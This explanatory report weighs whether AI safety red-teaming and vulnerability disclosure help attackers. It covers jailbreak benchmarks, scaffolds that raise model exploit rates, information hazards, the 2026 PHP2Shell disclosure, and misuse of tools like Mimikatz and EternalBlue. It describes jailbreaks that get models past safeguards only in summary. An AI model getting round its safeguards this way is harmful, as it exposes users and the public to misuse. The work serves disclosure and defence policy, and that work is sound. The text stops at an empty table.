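# Whether AI safety red-teaming spreads offensive expertise

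## What safety red teams build and how it could help attackers

AI safety red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find its weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a red team's task as a search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse. A related practice, the dangerous-capability evaluation, tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something seriously harmful, such as breaking into a company's network or making a pathogen. Developers use both practices to decide what safeguards a model needs and whether to release it.

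Testing a model for dangerous abilities and testing its safeguards both require some dangerous material. A tester who wants to know whether a model can explain a hazardous laboratory step must first write down the question and the right answer, and one who wants to know whether its safeguards hold must collect prompts that break safeguards. Test material means anything a red team produces for such tests, including questions, answer keys, prompts, attack software, specially trained models and transcripts. Some of it is offensive know-how, which means knowledge or skill that makes an attack easier, whether it is recorded in a file or held in a person's head.

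Hardly anyone denies that attackers could use such material, but researchers disagree about whether attackers need it and how much the risk matters. When Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) built *The WMDP Benchmark*, a public test of hazardous knowledge, they decided against filling it with sensitive information because such a dataset would itself make attackers more capable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from an association of AI developers, warns that reporting on biology tests can add to the risks being studied. *CyberDualEval* (2026), a test of how models respond to benign and harmful hacking requests, acknowledges that attackers could practise on the test or try out ways around safeguards, but considers this unlikely.

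### The material itself

Question sets are the simplest thing safety red teams build. Li and colleagues' benchmark has 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, and cost more than $200,000 to write. To make it safe to publish, they left out the hazardous knowledge itself and asked about precursors of dangerous techniques, neighbouring topics and individual components of weapons. A model that scores badly probably lacks the hazardous knowledge too, but a high score is weaker evidence that a model has it, because the model may know all the parts and still be unable to put them together.

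A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) rewrote 264 harmful requests using known jailbreak techniques, then sent the original and rewritten versions to eight open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, so its maker can't withdraw or patch the copies. The rewriting raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to 18.65%. Maple and colleagues published those rates but withheld the prompts, templates and code.

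Attack software ranges from a proof-of-concept exploit, code that shows a software flaw can be used in an attack, to whole systems built around an AI model. A scaffold is software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act in steps. A scaffold that lets the model carry out penetration tests or intrusions largely by itself is an agentic offensive framework; PentestGPT is an early example. Testers often try such systems on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) counted 113 systems that apply AI agents to security work and judged 60 directly offensive or useful to both attackers and defenders.

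A scaffold can greatly increase what a model can do. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common class of memory errors. With a scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when it had several. This gain required no retraining. It came from elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do by prompting, scaffolds or further training. Anyone with the scaffold and access to the model could have achieved the same gain.

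Red teams and researchers also train models to misbehave. For example, researchers at the University of Washington built Grover to write fake news because they thought defenders should study what an adversary could make. They published the code immediately and the trained model some months later. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) distinguishes between applying a standard training method to an existing model and doing the new research needed to make a model dangerous. It compares the second to gain-of-function work in virology, in which scientists give a virus new and possibly more harmful properties.

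Transcripts record a model's answers under attack, so the transcript of a successful attack can contain the harmful answer itself. Even the result alone can inform attackers by showing what is possible. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* repeats the observation that, in the 1940s, the most valuable secret of the nuclear bomb was that it could work.

Some tests, such as uplift studies, give participants know-how that they keep afterward. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes an uplift study as a comparison between two groups that attempt steps of a hazardous task. One group uses an AI model, and the control group uses, for example, only web search.

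### How it gets out

Know-how can leave a red team by four routes: publication, theft or accident, people changing employer, and absorption into other models.

Publication is the deliberate way red-team findings spread, and the hardest to reverse. Maple and colleagues treated each decision to disclose as irreversible because nobody can take back a published result.

The better a misuse test is, the more it matters if the tested model is stolen or accidentally leaked. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a misuse test is informative only if the testers are better than attackers at finding what a model can do. Developers can give testers that advantage by providing versions of the model without safety training, or by letting them train it for dangerous tasks. The advantage lasts only while attackers lack the same access, and a model stolen from such a test would be more useful to a criminal than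 the released version.

People take their skills with them when they move. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, lists hiring a rival's staff among the ordinary ways firms acquire each other's knowledge. The nuclear record suggests that it is not always obvious which movements to watch. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, notes that after 1991 Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would leave in large numbers for states that wanted a bomb. No such exodus occurred. States with nuclear ambitions had mostly sent their own scientists abroad to train, often in civilian laboratories, and then brought them home.

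The last route, training a model on a dangerous test set, is peculiar to AI. Someone can do this deliberately by fine-tuning a model (training it further) on the test examples, or a developer can do it by accident when collecting training data from the web. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* lists both. Accidental training also makes the test less useful, because correct answers reveal little about a model that has already seen them. Someone could later use what the model learned without ever having heard of the test.

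### Knowledge on paper and knowledge in the hands

What a recipient can do with leaked material depends on whether the knowledge in it is explicit or tacit, a distinction Carrigan takes from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so people can copy it and pass it on without meeting. Tacit knowledge is skill that comes from practice and that nobody has written down, and perhaps nobody could. Carrigan's example is the Iranian centrifuge programme. The engineers had the materials and plenty of information about how to build centrifuges, but many of the machines flew apart. They eventually found that technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, leaving traces of sweat and skin that were enough to unbalance a rotor turning at 60,000 revolutions a minute or more.

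People usually tell that story to show how much protection tacit knowledge gives. It also shows how thin that protection can be, because the missing skill, once found, can be written down in one sentence. The philosopher and sociologist Harry Collins distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge: weak, which people could write down but have not; somatic, which lives in the trained body; and communal, which comes from belonging to a group of practitioners. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) applies these categories to both hackers and would-be weapon makers.

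Building a safety test can put the weak kind of tacit knowledge into writing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a set of multiple-choice questions, written with the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific, about where a lack of tacit knowledge would hold up someone making a biological threat. Only people who have tried the procedure would know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. OpenAI has not published the set, presumably because the answer key collects what the open literature leaves out. It is less clear how much someone who stole it would gain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes tacit knowledge and laboratory skill as significant barriers for non-experts, but also reports that, according to a later analysis, such assessments overstate the barrier.

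Software differs in that people can run a working exploit without all the skill its author needed to write it.

### Information hazards and counterfactual uplift

Bostrom gave the general problem its name. An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread. The different forms he describes need different handling, and four of them bear on test material:

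- A data hazard lies in specifics, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or, in a red team's files, a working exploit.
- An idea hazard lies in the general notion, which may be all that a capable reader needs.
- An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that was already public. An attacker faces a long search among possible methods, and a list of what experts test for shortens it.
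- A template hazard arises when people can copy a way of working, such as a team's procedure or organisation.

Drawing attention to information can increase the risk of misuse even when it is already on the internet, which is called an attention hazard. Nonlinear, a charity incubator that summarised the later writing on the subject, gives the example of poisoned Tylenol capsules. Such poisoning had long been feasible, but cases clustered after the method was publicised. Nonlinear also warns experts not to assume that their knowledge is widely shared, since the typical criminal is not a mastermind. Secrecy can be risky too, because, as Bostrom observes, a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea can signal to an adversary that it is worth having.

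Counterfactual uplift is what an attacker gains from know-how beyond what was already available. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose measuring it for AI models by dividing the performance of people who have the model by that of people who have only conventional tools, such as web search. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and 5 means the model makes people five times as effective. If people without the model cannot do the task, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as the most serious warning.

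Few people have measured the added risk. Vaccaro and colleagues find that red-team reports rarely include a baseline of what motivated people could do without the model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) judged existing research insufficient to establish the added risk of open-weight models over older technology. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still finds that most evaluations lack systematic comparisons of this kind. These findings concern models, not the material used to test them. The right experiment for test material would compare people who have leaked prompts or tools with people who have the same models and internet access but not the leaked material.

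### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Publication also reaches defenders, who may gain more from it than attackers do. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers an account of when this happens. It followed a dispute over GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI released in stages from 2019 because it feared misuse. Critics of the delay drew on computer security, where researchers have long practised coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker of a flawed product first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. The argument was that attackers will find the flaw anyway and defenders need to know about it.

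Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers would have acquired the knowledge without the publication, by discovering it themselves or getting it from one another, and whether they can absorb and apply it. A novice cannot use a research result, and a first-rate team would have found it alone, so publication most helps attackers in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Which attackers fall in that zone depends on what is published. A scientific insight helps strong groups that had narrowly missed it, ready-made code helps weaker ones, and a trained model helps those who could not have paid for the training.

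The same two questions apply to defenders, but it also matters how many people will work on a remedy, whether a good one exists, and how hard it is to distribute. These factors favor defenders in the case of software flaws. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers can also find software flaws fairly easily on their own, so they learn less from publication. Defenders seem to benefit less in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only real remedy was to stop using master keys. Similarly, a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help defenders design a bomb shelter.

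Shevlane and Dafoe give three reasons why publishing AI research may be more like publishing flaws in locks than flaws in software. First, AI often exploits social habits rather than code. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone, they exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no one can patch. Second, detection is a weaker defence than it looks, because attackers can train their systems against the detector, and checking every call would mean surveillance and false alarms. Third, the defenders who matter may be large technology companies whose own researchers would have had the insight anyway, while many attackers would not. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

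This argument rests on examples, mostly of faked text and speech, rather than a count of attacks. Test material varies more in whether a fix is possible. A jailbreak for a model that runs only on its maker's servers resembles a software flaw, because the maker can change the safeguards for every user at once. If the model is open-weight, no one can do this, as Maple and colleagues also argue. With an answer key on pathogens, there is no flaw to patch.

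### A simple accounting

The trade-off fits into two short expressions, much cruder than Shevlane and Dafoe's list. When a red team publishes something, the attackers' gain is

n(1 − r)h

where n is the number of attackers who receive the material and use it, r is the chance that they would soon have had an equivalent anyway, and h is the harm each one adds. The defenders' gain is

fH

where H is the harm that attacks of this kind already do and f is the share of it that the disclosure removes. Publication reduces harm overall when fH is the larger.

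In this invented example, 50 attackers use the material (n = 50), each adds one unit of harm (h = 1), and existing harm is 60 units (H = 60).

| Chance attackers would have had it anyway (r) | Share of harm removed (f) | Attackers' gain | Defenders' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 5 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 45 | 12 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Publication does more good than harm only if r is above 0.76. The net benefit is large when r is 0.9, and the net harm is large when r is 0.1. Two people who agree about the material, the attackers and the remedy can therefore reach opposite conclusions about publication if they disagree about r.

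In the last row, nobody can fix anything, so f is zero and defenders gain nothing from publication. Publication then does net harm unless every attacker who could use the material would have had it anyway. The same is usually true of theft, because only the thief learns anything from it.

Researchers disagree about r partly because they disagree about what should count towards it. They often say that another group would soon have published the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave that out and ask what rule the whole field should follow. Suppose ten teams hold the same dangerous result and each expects the other nine to release it. Each team sets r close to 1 and publishes, so attackers get a result that the ten teams could together have withheld.

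The expressions also use averages, which work better for fraud than for pandemics. If h is large enough, a single recipient outweighs everything else. Maple and colleagues judged their material by its worst realistic harm rather than its typical harm, so they examined the results on indiscriminate weapons especially closely.

For any piece of test material that may have helped an attacker, the questions are what know-how the work created, how that know-how spread, and whether the people who received it gained anything they could not have got elsewhere. Nobody has good figures for most of this, but individual cases can still give a rough sense of scale.

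## What publishing software flaws does for attackers and defenders

Computer security has the longest record of people deliberately publishing offensive know-how. Researchers have released details of flaws in widely used software for more than thirty years, and attackers have read them. Economists and engineers have measured some of what followed, which nobody has yet done for AI test material.

### From secrecy to deadlines

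Until the early 1990s, someone who found a flaw usually told the vendor (the software's maker) or a closed circle of administrators. After a worm disabled a sizeable part of the internet in 1988, the US Defense Department funded a coordination centre, now called CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University to collect reports and pass them on privately. The centre generally said nothing in public until a fix existed, and some vendors were slow to write one. In 1993, the Bugtraq mailing list gave frustrated researchers an alternative. Anyone could post the full details of a flaw there, often with a working exploit, whether or not a fix was ready. This practice became known as full disclosure.

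Vendors objected to the publication of flaws. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, published an essay against what he called "information anarchy", blaming researchers for supplying the blueprints for that year's worms. By then a compromise was taking shape. CERT/CC had announced in 2000 that it would publish flaws 45 days after they were reported, whether or not a fix was available. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' products, has given vendors 90 days since 2014. Since 2021, when a vendor has fixed a flaw in time, the team has usually waited 30 days after the fix to publish the details, so that users can install it.

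Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2005) makes the best case for secrecy. If a program contains many flaws and two people seldom find the same one, publishing a flaw hardly reduces the stock that attackers can draw on, but it does give them that flaw to use on every machine whose owner is slow to patch. Rescorla looked for evidence that the stock was shrinking and found little.

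Supporters of full disclosure argue that a vendor has little incentive to fix a flaw nobody else knows about, because the vendor pays for the patch while its customers suffer the break-ins. The security writer Bruce Schneier argued in 2007 that vendors fix flaws reliably only under public scrutiny. Publication also lets users protect themselves before a patch exists, for instance by switching off the faulty feature.

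Coordinated disclosure with a deadline keeps much of that pressure and gives the vendor a head start on attackers. But a growing number of people must keep the flaw secret for weeks, and if the deadline passes without a fix, the researcher must either publish the flaw and expose users or back down.

### Does publicity hurry vendors?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) tested the incentive argument with records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that ran Bugtraq. It estimated that disclosure made a vendor who had not yet patched a flaw nearly two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment. If that likelihood were constant from day to day, disclosure would cut the average wait for a patch by about 60%. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner, and open-source vendors were faster than the rest.

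Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) found a less clear result in data that the team had released on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched for longer than privately reported ones. Selection could explain this, since researchers tended to report the worst flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. After adjusting for severity, year and type of vendor, the blogger concluded that private reporting made the wait for a patch 35% longer, in line with Arora and colleagues.

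However, the printed coefficients seem to imply the opposite. In this kind of model, a positive coefficient means that patches arrive sooner, and the main coefficient for private reporting is positive. At average severity, the model implies that vendors patched privately reported flaws faster in 2001 and 2002 and slower only in 2003. The model also fits the data poorly. Arora and colleagues checked their result against a second dataset, so their finding is still the better evidence. But it is more than twenty years old and depends on how well they adjusted for the choice of which flaws to publish.

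Newer figures from Project Zero are consistent with the idea that disclosure deadlines speed up fixes. Ryan Schoen reported in 2022 that vendors had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws the team sent them under its deadline between 2019 and 2021, and that the average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 in 2018. The data had no comparison group without a deadline, so other improvements could explain the trend.

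### What attackers do after publication

A zero-day attack exploits a software flaw before it is publicly disclosed. For their 2012 study *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras checked when malicious files that exploited known flaws had first appeared on 11 million computers whose owners shared data with the security company Symantec. They identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and eWeek reported a range of 19 days to 30 months. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on these flaws rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

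Both sides of the debate can use these numbers. Secrecy did not protect the victims of those 312 days. However, most of the early attacks reached few machines, and mass exploitation came after the flaws were public. The sample includes only flaws that someone was already exploiting, so it cannot show how often a flaw known only to its finder would have stayed harmless. It also cannot separate the effect of publication from the attacks' own growth, which may have exposed some of the flaws.

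Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham came closer to isolating the effect of publication in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015). They used alerts from companies' intrusion-detection systems to compare flaws that researchers had fully disclosed with flaws disclosed through limited channels, which inform the vendor first. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner and spread faster, and it exposed a larger share of the target companies, but it did not change the total volume of attacks. The effect of full disclosure was greater when researchers reported many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of overworked defenders.

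Most of the harm from full disclosure came from its timing, which is a good argument for telling the vendor first. The comparison is observational, because researchers chose the disclosure channel and may have chosen differently for flaws that were easy to attack.

A head start does not remove the problem, because a patch also reveals information. Attackers can compare a program before and after the update and work out what the vendor changed. In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Ashish Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang studied attacks on decoy machines. They found that attacks spiked when a vendor patched a previously secret flaw, then declined. When the flaw was already public, a patch reduced attacks.

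### Exploit code as a warning sign

Researchers often publish a proof-of-concept exploit along with the description of a flaw. The exploit is usually far from a complete attack tool, but it saves a reader the hardest part of building one. Defenders therefore want to know whether a published exploit means that attacks are coming.

Publishing software flaws helps attackers to some extent. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies*, Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci (2014) compared flaws that attackers had used with similar flaws that attackers had not used. Going by the standard severity score alone was hardly better than picking flaws at random. The existence of a proof-of-concept exploit was a much better guide, and an exploit for sale on criminal markets was better still. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute estimated in 2018 that a flaw with published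 exploit code was seven times as likely to be used in real attacks as one without it.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) combines such signals into a daily estimate, for every catalogued flaw, of the chance that someone will exploit it in the next 30 days. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023), by Jay Jacobs and colleagues, describes the third version, which they trained on 6.4 million observations of exploitation, using nearly 1,500 inputs that included published exploit code. Attackers had used only about 6% of all published flaws, so most scores are low. One PHP flaw had a score of 0.011, or roughly a 1% chance, in November 2026, according to its public catalogue entry, GCVE's *CVE-2025-6491* (2025). About two-thirds of flaws scored lower.

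None of this shows that publishing exploit code causes attacks. Researchers and criminals both prefer flaws in popular software that are practical to exploit, so published exploits and attacks would be correlated even if no criminal ever read a researcher's code. Some public exploits are also copied from attacks already under way. An administrator using EPSS to decide what to patch first needs only the forecast, so these distinctions don't matter. They do matter to someone deciding whether to publish, because the sevenfold difference probably overstates the causal effect.

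### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Rescorla's argument depends on how often flaws are rediscovered, which also affects r, the chance that attackers would soon have had an equivalent anyway. Two teams published very different estimates of the rediscovery rate in 2017.

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, obtained a private research group's collection of more than 200 zero-day flaws and exploits gathered over 14 years. *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that so little had been known about how often others find the same flaws that nobody could say whether governments should disclose them or keep them secret. Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. A flaw and its exploit lasted 6.9 years on average.

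In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris studied more than 4,300 flaws recorded for the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They estimated that 15% to 20% of flaws were rediscovered within a year, counting a flaw as rediscovered when more than one party independently reported it. For Android, the rate reached 20% within 90 days.

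The teams were measuring different events in different populations:

- The RAND flaws came from specialists who wanted exploits that would last, so they had reason to look in places where others did not. The other sample covers popular products in which many people, often using similar tools and hoping for a reward, search the same code.
- Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if the second finder made it public. Herr and colleagues could also count duplicate reports that stayed inside a vendor's records.

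Neither team could observe cases where a second finder kept a flaw for attacks, so both figures may underestimate r. A value near the RAND rate is reasonable for an obscure flaw in a difficult target, while a value closer to the higher figure suits a flaw that an ordinary search for browser flaws would find.

A working remedy can justify disclosure even when attackers would probably not have found the flaw themselves. In the invented example above, disclosure removed a fifth of existing harm and r had to exceed 0.76, so even the 20% estimate looks too low to justify publication. But a good patch removes far more harm. If f is 0.8, publication does net good at any r above 0.04, which is lower than both estimates.

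### The PHP flaws of October 2026

AI has changed the speed of nearly every step in this process. Defenders faced a large test of this with two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. Together the flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run commands on a server.

The PHP flaws also include a case of rediscovery. A developer had noticed the first signs of one flaw in 2024, but nobody found a practical way to exploit it, and the fix stalled. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault (PHP Foundation, *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security*, 2026). Calif was auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme that gave such projects access to restricted cybersecurity models (Krazit, *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, 2026).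 People who use similar models to search the same code are likely to find the same flaws more often than specialists working by hand. One case isn't enough to estimate a rate of rediscovery, but it is a reason to treat the 2017 estimates as low for flaws that current models can find.

After about ten weeks, the secrecy began to break down. Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the patches, though EconoTimes' *PHP Patched Two Critical Flaws Amid AI Research and Exploit Attempts* (2026) notes that the company could not tell whether the attack would have worked on real systems. The attacker may have stolen the details or found the flaw independently. On 20 October the flaws' catalogue numbers began to circulate online.

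Gooding (2026), in *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches*, reported that the PHP Foundation also accused Chainguard, a supplier of hardened software, of breaking the embargo. Chainguard's chief executive replied that reports of exploitation justified shipping fixes early. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing. Shipping a fix early protects one supplier's customers but lets attackers study it before everyone else has it.

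Attackers moved within minutes of the patches' release. The internet company Cloudflare had seen thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that Cloudflare saw tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by the following day. For comparison, the security firm Mandiant put the average time from patch to exploitation at 63 days for 2018 and 2019 and at 5 days for 2023.

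Attackers were similarly quick in two other cases from 2026. *WordPress Exploitation Underway (CVE-2026-63030)* (Ullrich, 2026) reports that attackers were exploiting a WordPress flaw by 20 July, the week after a security firm released details. For a flaw in cPanel, which web hosts use to manage servers, rfxn recorded 17 days of quiet probing before disclosure and then a 72-hour surge once someone published exploit code.

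Most of the PHP exploitation attempts failed. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports, from Google's findings, that hundreds of purported exploits appeared within days of the patches, and that most did not work and were probably written by AI. By 28 October, the decoy servers in GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had received 209,276 exploitation attempts, of which two had succeeded, both from one address. These figures don't give a success rate for real servers, because many of the decoys may not have been vulnerable. Still, Germany's cyber agency had expected attackers to get further, and faster, than they did.

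So many published exploits are broken that they are a weaker warning sign than they were when the EPSS researchers trained their model. The broken code gives defenders little protection against a capable attacker, who needs only one exploit that works. A researcher at the security startup Tolmo told reporters that the company's team had built a working exploit in less than a day. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes how China-linked hackers attacked targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls. So the disclosure seems to have helped skilled groups more than it helped less skilled attackers, at least in the first week. This fits Shevlane and Dafoe's point that recipients must be able to apply what they learn, though some of the skilled groups may have known about the flaws already.

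Attackers are also relying less on researchers for new flaws. According to Otto, Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. This is only one month of data, and better detection could explain part of the rise. If the rise continues, r will go up, and a researcher who stays silent will protect fewer people.

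The PHP disclosure seems to have done more good than harm. In *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, Whittaker (2026) credits months of private coordination with averting a wave of mass break-ins. The largest web hosts got their fixes during that period, before the public release. Whittaker also thinks defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

### When disclosure pays

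Disclosure worked as well as it did because PHP had a responsible vendor, a fix was possible, and enough users installed it. None of these conditions held perfectly. The PHP Foundation admits that indecision and understaffing delayed the fix for the fault first noticed in 2024. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that on the day of the release, operators had to work out whether they ran PHP at all and where to get the update. Arghire's *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that someone published another PHP flaw two days after the patches, and that users were still waiting for a fix on 19 November.

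When an AI model runs behind an interface, its developer is clearly responsible for fixing flaws, and users have nothing to install. It is doubtful, though, whether the developer can fully fix them. A developer can block a particular jailbreak quickly, but a reworded version may still work, and broader safeguards may block legitimate requests. The case for publishing the details is also weaker than it was for PHP, where millions of server operators had to learn that they needed to act. With an AI model, a private report can reach the developer, who is the only one able to make the change. Publication can still put pressure on a slow developer or warn others whose models have the same weakness.

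An open-weight model usually has a known maker too, and the maker can release a safer version. But while a website's owner updates PHP to avoid being attacked, someone misusing a model has good reason to keep the old copy. Disclosure can help companies that run the model for their own customers. Otherwise defenders have to protect the likely targets, for example by patching the software that the model might help someone attack.

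None of the three conditions holds in the ordinary sense for a biological hazard. No vendor is responsible for a pathogen, a vaccine can take months or years to develop, and people then have to agree to be vaccinated. The nearest thing to a vendor may be the companies that make DNA to order, which can screen orders for dangerous sequences. A researcher who finds a gap in that screening can tell the companies privately, and they can close it without the public learning how it worked.

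## Hacking tools built for testing and used by criminals

A published flaw loses most of its value to attackers once people install the patch. A hacking tool stays useful longer because its users can keep adding new exploits. Much of what it does after a break-in, such as collecting passwords, also doesn't depend on any one flaw. Security professionals write these tools to test their clients' networks. Attackers have downloaded free ones, pirated commercial ones and stolen private ones.

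### Free and pirated tools

The security researcher H. D. Moore released Metasploit, a free collection of exploits with a common way of running them, in 2003. The user picks an exploit and pairs it with a payload, the code that runs on the target once the exploit works. Before Metasploit, testers often had to find and repair a separate script for each flaw. The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and sells an extended version, but the core is still free.

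Even skilled attackers who could write something better use Metasploit. The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) describes how Turla, an espionage group, had used it for two years to get a first foothold in networks. If the intrusion failed, defenders found only the traces of a tool that anyone could have used.

Benjamin Delpy, a French programmer, released Mimikatz in 2011 to show Microsoft that a flaw in Windows was serious. Windows kept users' passwords in memory in a form that an intruder could recover. Microsoft had not treated this as a serious flaw because the intruder would already need control of the machine. But an intruder who controls one office computer can use Mimikatz to collect the password of any administrator who has logged in to it, and then use that password to reach the rest of the network. Within months of its release, attackers had used Mimikatz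 against DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified the identity of websites.

Cobalt Strike is a commercial hacking tool that dates from 2012. Its main component, Beacon, runs on a compromised machine and receives commands from the operator's command-and-control server. Its current owner, Fortra, sells it to professional testers, but criminals use "cracked" copies, which work without a licence. Microsoft reports that attackers used a cracked copy against Ireland's health service in 2021. They had hijacked more than 80% of its IT system by the time they demanded a ransom. According to Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026), attackers favour Cobalt Strike because it is flexible, familiar and easy to use, because defenders find it hard to detect and remove, and because its source code leaked long ago.

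### Who uses which tools

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the Israeli security company Intezer, made the most systematic attempt to find out which attackers use which free tools. Counting mentions in security companies' reports would have missed many cases. Intezer's *Turning Open Source Against Malware* (2020) explains that many of the tools are libraries, code that programmers build into larger programs, where analysts seldom notice it.

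In *The OST map*, Litvak describes a way round this. He compiled each project with many different settings to generate the patterns of code it could leave in a finished program. He then searched for those patterns in a database of millions of malware samples, some of which security companies had already linked to particular groups. The Daily Swig counts 80 projects plus 29 script-based tools that Litvak added from published reports, which makes 109, but ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) gives a total of 129.

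Litvak found that attackers at every level used free tools, from the criminals behind the TrickBot malware to state-backed spies such as the DarkHotel group. They most often adopted remote access tools, which let them control a computer from afar, and memory-injection libraries, which run code inside another program. Mimikatz was the dominant tool for moving through a network. Some groups pasted in code they hardly understood and forgot to remove incriminating traces. Others customised the code, and the most capable built it into their own toolsets.

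Few attackers used software for stealing stored credentials, a category in which Litvak did not include Mimikatz. Litvak believed that criminals already had better products from underground forums. Few attackers used tools that took real understanding to operate, either, even when the tools were plainly powerful.

These exceptions are better evidence of counterfactual uplift than the long list of adoptions. If criminals can buy a better password stealer from each other, a researcher who releases one gives them almost nothing, and r is close to 1. The popularity of the injection libraries suggests that the free versions were better or cheaper than the alternatives available to attackers. The neglect of complicated tools suggests that many attackers could not have used them anyway. But the map records only whether a group used a tool, not how many attacks depended on it or what the group would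 have done without it.

State-backed groups have continued to use these tools. In *Red Team Tools in the Hands of Cybercriminals and Nation States*, Hilt and Zahravi list 15 open-source examples, including Metasploit and Mimikatz. They argue that free tools matter most to poorer states, which can now run operations they could not run before.

### Two thefts with very different results

In December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that state-sponsored hackers had stolen the tools its red team used on clients. They ranged from simple scripts to frameworks resembling Cobalt Strike and Metasploit. FireEye (2020) published hundreds of countermeasures the same day, mostly rules that security products could use to recognise the tools, along with a list of the flaws users needed to patch. FireEye had seen no sign of anyone using the tools, and *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020),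 an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, records no reports of misuse either.

EternalBlue had a much worse outcome. The US National Security Agency (NSA) built this exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing, and it could take over a computer across a network without the user doing anything. Former officials later said the agency had used it for more than five years before warning Microsoft. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017. A month later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers posted the exploit online for anyone to download.

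On 12 May 2017, attackers launched WannaCry, a worm that spread using EternalBlue and encrypted files for ransom. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted around a third of England's hospital trusts. On 27 June, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, hidden in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread from there to multinational companies. NotPetya combined EternalBlue with password theft modelled on Mimikatz, so it could get into one unpatched computer and then log in to patched ones. *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) repeats an estimate that North Korean and Russian attacks with the NSA's tools cost more than $10 billion.

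| | FireEye's tools | EternalBlue |
|---|---|---|
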